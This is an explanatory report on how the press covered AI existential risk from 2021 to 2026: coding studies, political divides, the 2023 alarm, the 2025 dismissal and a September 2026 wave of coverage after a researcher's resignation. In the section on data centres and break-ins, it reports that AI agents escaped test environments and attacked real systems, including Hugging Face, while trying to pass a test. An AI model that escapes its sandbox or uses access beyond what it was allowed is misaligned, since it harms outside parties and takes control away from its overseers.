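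The ranking is less certain than its decimals make it look. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 effects by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other, but GPT-4o matched their choices much less well. It scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers therefore kept only the six of their twelve categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases. One of the dropped categories was the concentration of power, which the journalist Jasmine Sun considers a main source of public anger at AI. Existential risk ranks fifth of the remaining six, and its rank among all twelve is unknown.

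*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) provides some support for the top of the ranking. It found that New York Times and Wall Street Journal articles on generative AI, which produces text and images, most often discussed its effects on society and the economy.

### Differences between countries

Allaham and colleagues compared six world regions and found that the categories of AI risk ranked in much the same order in each, with societal risks first and legal risks second. Existential risk received the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent of articles in each, compared with 6.7 percent in North America. Africa had the lowest share. Middle Eastern outlets wrote about unsafe content roughly twice as often as outlets elsewhere.

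Part of this uniformity may come from the sample, which contains only articles in English and none from Latin America. In many countries English is the language of a minority or of former colonial rule, and coverage in Arabic, Hindi or French could look quite different. The researchers also failed to retrieve about three quarters of the articles they had selected, mostly because of paywalls or missing pages.

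*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, looked more closely at six countries, using the same database and period. It found 12,385 articles that reported negative effects. This time the researchers used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did far better with these categories, scoring 0.90 against a sample of 300 effects coded by hand. The table covers four of the seven categories and gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each one.

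| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

The other three categories were privacy and security, people's dependence on AI, and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The countries differed significantly in every category except privacy. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why South African and Israeli outlets wrote so much about discrimination and toxic content, but they did not test this.

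Existential risk has no separate rank in this second study because it falls under the category of safety, failures and limitations. That category was most common in Israel (21.4 percent) and the United States (20 percent). It covers both AI that escapes human control and chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so a high figure could mean that journalists fear AI's power or that they find it unreliable.

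### Left and right

Allaham and colleagues sorted 7,893 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. In articles about the safety and failures of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, extinction and loss of control over civilisation, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on systems that work badly, such as a chatbot with no real moral compass. The researchers illustrated this contrast with examples and did not count how often each side wrote about extinction.

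In their 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles on harm and left-leaning outlets in 6.8 percent. For environmental damage, the shares were 0.7 and 2.4 percent. The gap on existential risk is modest, and some of the regional figures behind it come from very few articles. Right-leaning outlets in Australia and its neighbours had the highest share anywhere, 23.1 percent, but the sample includes very little of their coverage, and three articles out of 13 would produce that figure. The two studies also draw on the same database for the same years, so neither independently confirms the other.

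Right-leaning and left-leaning American outlets often meant opposite things when they mentioned the same category of risk. Right-leaning outlets wrote about discrimination and toxic content in 36 percent of articles, compared with 25 percent for left-leaning ones. Their examples included Google's Gemini depicting the founding fathers as people of colour, and the possibility that ChatGPT's answers were skewed against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a mistaken facial recognition match. On malicious use, each side warned that the other would use AI to spread its propaganda.

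Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 40 percent of articles in outlets just right of centre, the highest share of any group, compared with 37 percent in left-leaning outlets and 26 percent in right-leaning ones. The share therefore does not rise or fall steadily across the political spectrum. The right-leaning group is small, at roughly 460 articles.

A similar division, though not over extinction, appeared in Europe before ChatGPT. In 2018, right-leaning British outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination, bias and privacy. French newspapers divided from 2020 onwards, with those on the left writing more about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, and those on the right more about innovation and the economy.

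Right-leaning outlets' attention to existential risk fits the worries of Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson better than the optimism of Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. But an article can mention a risk without endorsing it, and some of the articles may have mocked the idea. The data also end in October 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and AI safety became more partisan in Washington.

### Journalists as actors in a drama

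These counts treat journalists as people who select from what others say. João Magalhães and Rik Smit, who studied The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, think journalists also become participants in the struggle over AI that they narrate. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães and Smit describe AI coverage as a "mediated technological drama" involving governments, companies, experts and citizens.

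Magalhães and Smit dispute the common claim that journalists have simply hyped AI. The three newspapers were fascinated by systems such as ChatGPT, but they also reported conflict and doubt, and all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The newspapers shared a belief in "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will certainly transform society, though nobody knows how. This belief can underlie both hopeful articles about cures and fearful ones about extinction.

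Magalhães argues that journalists have served the interests of the big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. If reporters assume that AI is coming whatever anyone does, they can quote a safety advocate's warning of catastrophe at length and still treat the advocate's call for a pause or a ban as eccentric. The assumption is less of an obstacle to advocates who ask only for safety standards.

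The drama account helps explain how coverage can be both led by industry and full of dread, which a scale from positive to negative cannot capture. But it is an interpretation that would be hard to disprove, since almost any public dispute has rival parties and an uncertain ending. Three prestigious newspapers are also a narrow base for conclusions about journalism in general.

### Television and radio

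Nearly all of this evidence comes from written news. There seem to be no systematic studies of how television and radio cover AI risk, so it is unclear whether broadcasters are more or less alarmist than newspapers. One likely reason for this gap is that researchers can search newspaper archives by keyword but need recordings and transcripts to study broadcasts, and transcripts leave out the pictures and music.

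The most direct evidence about broadcasting is one remark by a British technology journalist whom Brennen and colleagues interviewed. The journalist said that broadcasters were particularly prone to returning to the same sources, and that people who speak well and have "a plausible manner" may keep being invited for too long. If so, television would concentrate attention on even fewer experts than newspapers do, and would favour advocates and opponents who perform well on camera.

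## From alarm in 2023 to dismissal in 2025

In late 2022, newspapers rarely mentioned AI risk. In 2023 it caused alarm on front pages, and by the end of 2025 senior American officials had declared the fear disproved. The alarm is well documented because several researchers counted articles from the months around ChatGPT's release. There seems to be no comparable count for 2025, so the evidence for the later dismissal is mainly editorials, essays and statements by officials.

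### The year before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal to find out whether the American press was hyping AI or was disappointed in it. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the results don't cover the boom that followed. Three graduate students coded the articles, and their agreement was generally above the usual standard of 0.80.

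Vicsek and colleagues looked for "hype rhetoric" (grandiose expectations, such as comparisons of AI to fire or electricity) and "disappointment rhetoric" (statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises). Most articles contained neither. Disappointment was more common than hype and sometimes dominated an article, as when The New York Times presented IBM's Watson as a lesson in hubris. Hype usually took up only a sentence or two and came from people with a stake in the product. The number of articles was also below its 2019 peak. Vicsek and colleagues conclude that the newspapers were mildly disillusioned and that their expectations had become modest, though still more positive than negative.

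The positive balance depends on The Wall Street Journal, which supplied almost half of the articles. Overall, benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent. In the other two newspapers combined, costs outweighed benefits in 46 percent of articles, and benefits outweighed costs in 34 percent.

Even the critical articles seldom raised the concerns of AI safety advocates. The most common complaint, in 53 percent of articles, was that AI had technical shortcomings. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Terms such as "superintelligence" rarely appeared, usually as examples of unrealistic visions. Activists of any kind were sources in just eight articles.

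### What changed when ChatGPT came out

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with coverage from the six months after. They used Google to find articles on their 18 free news sites and kept 5,846 articles, which contained 49,120 sentences about AI. Their software marked the situations described in those sentences, such as warnings.

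The sites published an average of 132 articles a month before the release and 842 after it, more than six times as many. The study's summary says attention rose tenfold, which these averages do not support. Google may favour recent pages, which would exaggerate the rise, but public searches for AI surged at the same time. Some outlets had barely covered the subject before, and only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles came from the first six months.

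The share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose modestly, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, while the total number of articles surged. Together, these increases imply that the number of articles with a danger-related situation rose from about 50 a month to about 377. That number would still have reached about 317 if the share had stayed the same, so the public read much more about the dangers of AI mainly because overall coverage of AI grew.

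The way articles discussed danger changed more sharply. Warnings tripled as a share of all the situations the software found. Two of the researchers read 400 danger-related sentences, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a defence against it, or neither. The share of sentences in which AI was judged the source rose from 35 to 64 percent for one researcher and from 31 to 67.5 percent for the other.

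Much of this increase came from coverage of specific misuses that ChatGPT had made easier, such as fraudulent emails and cheating in exams. Most of the rest came from vague references to danger. The share of danger-related sentences that mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without specifying them roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 percent. The advocates worry about superintelligent machines, but the share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9 percent, with 15 articles before the release and 100 after.

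Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to prove that ChatGPT caused these changes. Two of the best-known warnings of 2023, the letter calling for a pause and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, fell within the same six months. A third, the statement on extinction, came out one day before the data end, so it can hardly have affected the results.

### Three warnings in the spring of 2023

*Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) surveyed British press coverage of the subject by searching for newspaper articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The search returned about 200, the earliest from 2007. For years, the articles featured a small group of people, including the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and, increasingly, Elon Musk. When Rees and others set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012, some tabloids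 called it the centre for Terminator studies.

In 2023 the warnings began to come from people who built AI. The Financial Times reported the pause letter in April as an appeal by more than a thousand eminent people from universities, politics and the technology industry. In early May, newspapers reported that Hinton, one of the "godfathers" of AI, had left Google and was warning of existential risk. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three stories gave reporters famous names and a message short enough for a headline.

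Within days, the British articles turned to regulation. The last one in Nerlich's search reported that the United States would join a summit on "existential" AI risk planned by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Nerlich summarised selected articles and did not code them, so the survey shows who the main figures were but not how common each view was. The search also missed articles that discussed extinction without using the phrase "existential risk".

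In "What they're not telling you about ChatGPT", Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 British headlines about AI from January 1 to May 30, 2023. The monthly count rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. They classified 37 percent of the headlines as "impending danger" and 26 percent as explanation. Only 13 percent were about something useful that AI could do. The danger theme made up 50 percent of headlines in the Daily Star and 47 percent in The Times, but about a third in The Guardian, The Independent and The Telegraph. Roe and Perkins found no clear division between left-wing and right-wing newspapers.

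The "impending danger" theme was broad enough to include a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk, so the 37 percent does not measure talk about extinction. Headlines also tend to be more dramatic than their articles. Allaham and colleagues looked at whole articles and found existential risk in just under 3 percent of them.

Some of the coverage was sensational. According to one headline quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it. Around the time of the extinction statement, several outlets reported that a military drone had attacked its own operator in a simulation. *Let's All Calm Down About AI's 'Extinction Risk'* (Olson, 2023) recounts that no such simulation had taken place and that an Air Force colonel had mistakenly described a thought experiment as a real event.

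Frightening stories also drew readers. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes a Guardian journalist saying that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. A Financial Times essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the newspaper's website the day it appeared. A critic chose these examples, and nobody has systematically compared the readership of alarming and reassuring AI stories, but the examples suggest that editors had a commercial reason to run more stories like these.

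### Critics answer within days

The press published objections while the alarm was still high. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, complained in mid-May, two weeks after the news about Hinton, of science fiction "dressed up as science" and asked people to focus on present problems. The day after the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that its signatories were not behaving as if they believed it. They wrote that industry leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

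Other writers suspected a commercial motive. UnHerd's *The cynical hysteria around AI* (2023) asked why technology billionaires were pretending to be scared, and The Irish Times' *Forget Skynet, AI is more likely to terminate low-pay jobs* (2023) said such talk was good for business. The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning* also distrusted the companies, comparing the signatories to a burglar who lectures you about your locks, but it accepted that the danger was "very real indeed".

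In late June 2023, the scientific journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand that distracts from the real issues. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. It called for future consultations, including Sunak's summit, to involve researchers who study AI's harms and people from communities at risk.

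The philosopher Huw Price, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre with Rees, thought the editors had broken a basic rule of risk management, which is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Nature and the machines*, written that July, he and Matthew Connelly called the editorial "a serious failure of judgement". Price (2024) makes the argument more fully in *Big bang, low bar*, whose title is a slogan for this rule.

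Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in cold weather, and managers overruled them. The managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. Price suggests that a risk to the whole human species should be no greater than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly one in 10 million. On this view, people who want to dismiss the risk must show that it is extremely unlikely, while those who want to study it need only show that it is credible.

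Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Price replies that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that risk managers often have to work with expert judgement. The second is that the rule would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts have suggested for AI are far from tiny. This reply is weaker than the first because it depends on whose estimates one believes, and many of AI's critics consider such numbers guesswork. Price's rule is still a good argument against dismissing the risk in a few lines. The editors also feared that talk of doomsday distracts people from present harms, and the rule is no help in determining whether it does.

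Some people outside the advocates' camp agreed that the editors had been too hasty. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, mocked "AGI Doomster Twitter" but took its side because the editorial had dismissed the risk without engaging with it. In TIME that August, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued for discussing both doomsday risks and present harms. Price likewise calls the polarisation between the two camps unnecessary, since good regulation would have to address both concerns.

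### The money and the subculture

A week after the editorial, The Washington Post published a story on how elite universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". According to Price, the story called existential risk purely hypothetical and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. Stories like this changed the tone of coverage and shifted its subject from a technology that might be dangerous to a group of people with unusual beliefs, rich donors and growing influence.

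In an essay defending this frame, Weiss-Blatt argues that journalists were quoting warnings of catastrophe without explaining that many came from two overlapping movements, effective altruism and "rationality", an online community devoted to better reasoning. Weiss-Blatt also criticizes reporters for rarely mentioning the main funders: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who later went to prison for fraud. The essay calls for reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work.

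These are reasonable questions about any source, and readers of the 2023 headlines seldom got answers. But knowing who a person's donors and friends are doesn't show whether their warning is correct. The frame also fits some advocates much better than others. Hinton became famous for research on neural networks and had spent years at Google, so a story about a subculture explains little about why he was worried.

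### From safety to opportunity

Governments at first adopted the advocates' language. Price notes that by autumn 2023, existential risk had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Commission president's speech to the European Parliament. That November, Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm.

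The French government named its own meeting, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain objected partly because the declaration did too little to address national security, so its refusal does not show that it had stopped worrying about AI.

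Freethink also reported a more general shift over the past year from seeing AI as a threat to seeing it as an opportunity. Weiss-Blatt adds that the advocates adapted by talking less about extinction and more about national security and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Weiss-Blatt considers this moving the goalposts, but it could equally be an ordinary attempt to find words that a new audience would listen to, particularly after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025.

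### GPT-5 and the claim that the fears were wrong

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. Many people had expected a big step towards artificial general intelligence, and Obsolete describes the model as something of a letdown. GPT-5 set records on standard tests, but bugs spoiled the launch, and OpenAI angered users by shutting off its older models, though it quickly reversed that decision. Talk of a financial bubble in AI was also growing.

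David Sacks, a White House official and technology investor, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, also a technology investor and the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence a harmful distraction that was now "effectively proven wrong".

Obsolete's author interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance for an article in MIT Technology Review, and found them relieved, frustrated and largely unmoved. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, was thankful for more time. Daniel Kokotajlo called the officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that experts had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take many decades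 and now mostly expected it within 20 years. Toner thought many people should be working on the problem even if AGI were 30 years away.

Russell's point is logically sound. A disappointing product may be evidence about when very powerful AI will arrive, but not about whether it would be safe. GPT-5 was poor evidence even about timing, given its record scores. Russell's point is less reassuring for advocates who had relied on short deadlines, because a pause is harder to justify if the danger is decades away. Most of the interviewees did say they expected very powerful AI slightly later than they had a year earlier.

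The officials' claim mattered more as a sign of who now held power than as an argument. In 2023, heads of government had discussed existential risk as a serious possibility. By late 2025, people who believed it had been refuted were advising the American president on AI.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Public attention to many problems rises and falls in a similar way, according to the economist Anthony Downs. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, an article about concern for the environment, Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

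1. **Pre-problem stage.** A bad situation exists and may alarm experts or interest groups, but most of the public has not noticed it.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events suddenly make the public aware of the problem, and people are confident that society can soon do something effective about it.
3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
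4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.** Some people become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a different issue captures their attention.
5. **Post-problem stage.** The issue receives little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the organisations and policies that people created to deal with it often survive.

The beginning of the AI story fits Downs's account well. Before ChatGPT, a few specialists worried about existential risk, but the newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied hardly mentioned it. ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 were the dramatic events, and the proposed six-month pause and the Bletchley summit reflected some hope of a quick response. But Downs thought conditions were usually worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards. Existential risk from AI is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, so the danger could grow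 while attention falls.

The third stage fits only in part. By 2025 the people talking about the drawbacks of safety, such as lost growth or falling behind China, were mainly officials and investors. That does not show that the public had weighed those drawbacks and decided against safety. The critics of June 2023 thought the problem was speculative or a distraction, and did not object to the drawbacks of addressing it. In Downs's cycle, the public tires of a problem it still believes in, and there is no stage in which influential people deny that the problem is real.

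It is also unclear whether the fourth stage took place, because nobody has shown that the number of stories about existential risk fell between 2023 and 2025. The language of governments did demonstrably change. The figures for coverage of AI as a whole do not follow a single rise and fall either. In the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues tracked, coverage grew from about 2016, peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023.

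The fifth stage is more convincing. In 2025 the British institute still existed under its new name, the European Union was putting its AI Act into effect, and California had passed SB 53, which Obsolete calls the first major American AI safety law. This matches an early test of the theory, which Downs had based on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) examined 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas that allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. The data concern government agencies over decades, so they cannot show how newspapers behave over two years, but they suggest that a subject rarely returns to where it started when the public loses interest.

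Product launches explain the timing of the swing from alarm to dismissal better than boredom does. ChatGPT impressed people, which made warnings about more powerful systems easier to believe. Those warnings became easier to dismiss when GPT-5 disappointed people. At most of the outlets that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, between half and three quarters of the AI articles published after ChatGPT's release mentioned it by name.

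Politics helps explain the change in tone. After ChatGPT's release, references to executives, politicians and other leaders became about 1.7 times as common in sentences about AI. Journalists who report what leaders say will produce different stories when the leaders change, even if the journalists' own views stay the same. In 2023 those leaders included Sunak, who was planning a safety summit, and in 2025 they included Vance and Sacks.

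If products and politics drive the coverage, alarm should return whenever a new system impresses people or powerful figures start to worry again. Its return in September 2026 fits this explanation but does not refute Downs, whose last stage allows for revivals.

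## The wave of coverage in September 2026 and what followed

On September 4, 2026, a Spectator columnist complained in *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) that the press was neglecting AI. According to the column, a Russian drone had selected its own final target at a Ukrainian petrol station and killed three civilians, and the news got a few paragraphs in a few places. By the columnist's "unscientific count", mainstream outlets ran 156 articles about hosepipe bans in a single weekend. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and for about two weeks the possible extinction of humanity was a leading story.

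### From a post to the evening news

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He was little known outside those companies. On September 8 he posted a thread on X accusing both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that its developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by 2030, and that staff at Anthropic carry on because they think nobody else would act responsibly if they stopped. He wanted American companies to agree on a slower pace, and thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. ANI's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reproduced the thread almost in full.

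The Wall Street Journal interviewed Coxon and published its story the same day. Within minutes of the post, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Two other safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes both as Anthropic staff. But Benton had left in late August for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, the Journal's profile of Coxon, reprinted by Hindustan Times.

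CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon that evening. On September 9, Bret Baier interviewed him on Fox News, and Axios ran an interview under the headline *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). When asked about Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's Newsnight, Geoffrey Hinton called it "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god."

The post had 70 million views by that day's PBS News Hour and more than 150 million by the following afternoon. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure probably overstates the audience, since one person can account for several views.

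Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders demanded a pause. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a close ally of President Trump, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. A former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. At his daughter's field hockey game, two parents asked Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, what was going on.

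The story grew again on September 12, when Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called for a slowdown. Altman added that OpenAI would delay its public share sale until 2027, according to The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*. Amodei also published a 3,800-word essay on the danger. This was new and unusual for reporters, because the heads of the two companies Coxon had accused of recklessness now agreed with part of his case. Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News column, reports that Amodei told Cooper he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but thought the chance of things going wrong was not that high.

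On September 14, President Trump called the warnings a hoax, which turned a dispute within the industry into one between the industry and the White House. NBC's *Today* programme opened that morning with "Doomsday warning!" AI was the top story on ABC, NBC and CBS that evening, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). Two days later, *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (Charles, 2026) reported Bilal Chughtai's resignation. TIME put "The AI Tipping Point" on its cover. Coxon's post started the wave, but it probably would not have lasted two weeks without these later events.

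Nobody seems to have counted the articles or broadcasts, so the size of the wave is known only from indirect measures. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, another reprint from the Journal, reports that page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold and set a record. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000 percent from August to September. Few people are likely to have searched for that phrase in August, so a small number of new searches could produce a large percentage increase. Both figures measure curiosity and may include people who think the idea is ridiculous.

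### Four earlier warnings

Several better-known people had already said much the same as Coxon. Lichtenberg, an editor at Fortune, compares Coxon's resignation with earlier departures and with a letter that employees of AI companies signed in July 2026.

| Date | Warning | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to speak freely about the risks | No comparable figure |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
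| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic's safeguards team, saying "the world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | No comparable figure |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | More than 150 million views in two days |

The figures cover different lengths of time, and counts from X leave out people who read Hinton's comments in The New York Times. Even so, Coxon's audience was about 25 times Leike's and 150 times Sharma's.

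Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's and finds nothing obviously new in the argument. But the wording differed. Leike's best-known line was a complaint about a company's priorities, and Sharma's warning of peril was vague. Coxon said who might die and by when, which is easier to put in a headline.

Lichtenberg also thinks that no earlier warning drew such an immediate response from politicians of both parties. That is fair for the US Congress, but the warnings of spring 2023 led to an international summit within six months, so the 2026 response stands out for its speed.

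The press was also covering AI when Sharma resigned. That month Kurtz, the media analyst at Fox News, wrote about a sudden burst of alarm in the media, but much of the excitement was about products. In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, Read described enthusiasts who compared AI to the first weeks of Covid, mainly because new software agents could write programs and organise files with little help. In *AI #155*, Zvi mentioned that "various people" had resigned from the leading companies, found none of their statements reassuring, and then discussed the stock market.

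### Data centres, break-ins and colleagues

One explanation for the difference is that data centres had already made AI a political issue by the time of Coxon's warning. When Hinton left Google, few voters had an opinion about them. Lichtenberg cites three polling and research organisations that say majority opposition to data centres emerged in February and March 2026. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

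This helps explain why politicians repeated the warning, since officials whose voters already resent AI companies take little risk in doing so. It explains less about the tens of millions of people who read the post on the first night. Many opponents of data centres are worried about their electricity bills, which doesn't give them a reason to believe warnings of extinction.

The second explanation is that AI had recently done something alarming. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, an AI start-up, which hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked together. By contrast, the rogue military drone that several outlets reported on in 2023 turned out to be a thought experiment.

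People disagree about how much these break-ins prove. In *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a newspaper article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, two reporters said the agents had done what they were told, which was to pass a test, and warned against crediting software with intentions. But agents that attack another company to pass a test are poorly controlled whether or not they intend anything. The incidents therefore support Coxon's claim that the companies cannot fully control their systems, though they are much weaker evidence that later systems will kill everyone.

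These two conditions were not enough. The July letter was written after voters had turned against data centres and OpenAI's models had escaped, yet it attracted no comparable attention. Its signatories included founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, who were far more senior than Coxon. The signatories were asking for government support for technical tools, and there was no single person with a story for television to interview.

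Amrith Ramkumar, the Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon, explained in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) why the warning drew wide attention. He stressed that Coxon was leaving the industry and no longer had "skin in the game", and also cited the severity of Coxon's claims and their timing, after the break-ins. Leaving cannot be the main reason, since Leike and Sharma had left their companies too. But it did weaken the usual suspicion that such warnings are advertising. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees must stay for six to own any of their shares, so he left with none.

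Ramkumar also pointed out that Coxon's colleagues could have distanced themselves from him, but Hubinger, one of the company's leading scientists, publicly agreed with him instead. This probably mattered a great deal, because Coxon's central claim was about what people inside the companies believe. Hubinger's reply is good evidence for that claim but much weaker evidence that the belief is correct, and many news reports moved quickly from the first point to the second.

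Some opponents also claimed that advocates had staged the affair. Coxon told the Journal that he made the decision alone and then sought advice from friends and people who work on AI safety. Researchers at AI safety nonprofits quickly spread his posts. According to Althouse (2026), in a blog post that doubts him, *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, he told The Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation beforehand to promote the announcement. Help from a network could explain a fast start, but it is a poor explanation for 150 million views, given that ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn about 8,000 in more than a year.

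### The availability cascade

Lichtenberg's last explanation is less flattering to the public. It is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a belief spreads because people keep hearing it. People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. When someone describes a vivid danger in public, many listeners cannot check it, so they treat other people's apparent belief as evidence and pass the warning on. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem careless about a matter of life and death. As the danger comes up more often, it becomes easier to recall, so more people judge it likely and repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein add that activists can set off or feed the process deliberately.

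The number of people who believe something can mislead. Suppose a thousand people speak one after another about whether a danger is real. Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three, and each hears what the earlier speakers said but not what their clues were. The first two have clues pointing to danger and say the danger is real. The third has a clue pointing the other way, but reasons that two clues outweigh one and agrees with them. Everyone after that is in the same position, so all thousand declare the danger real on the basis of two clues.

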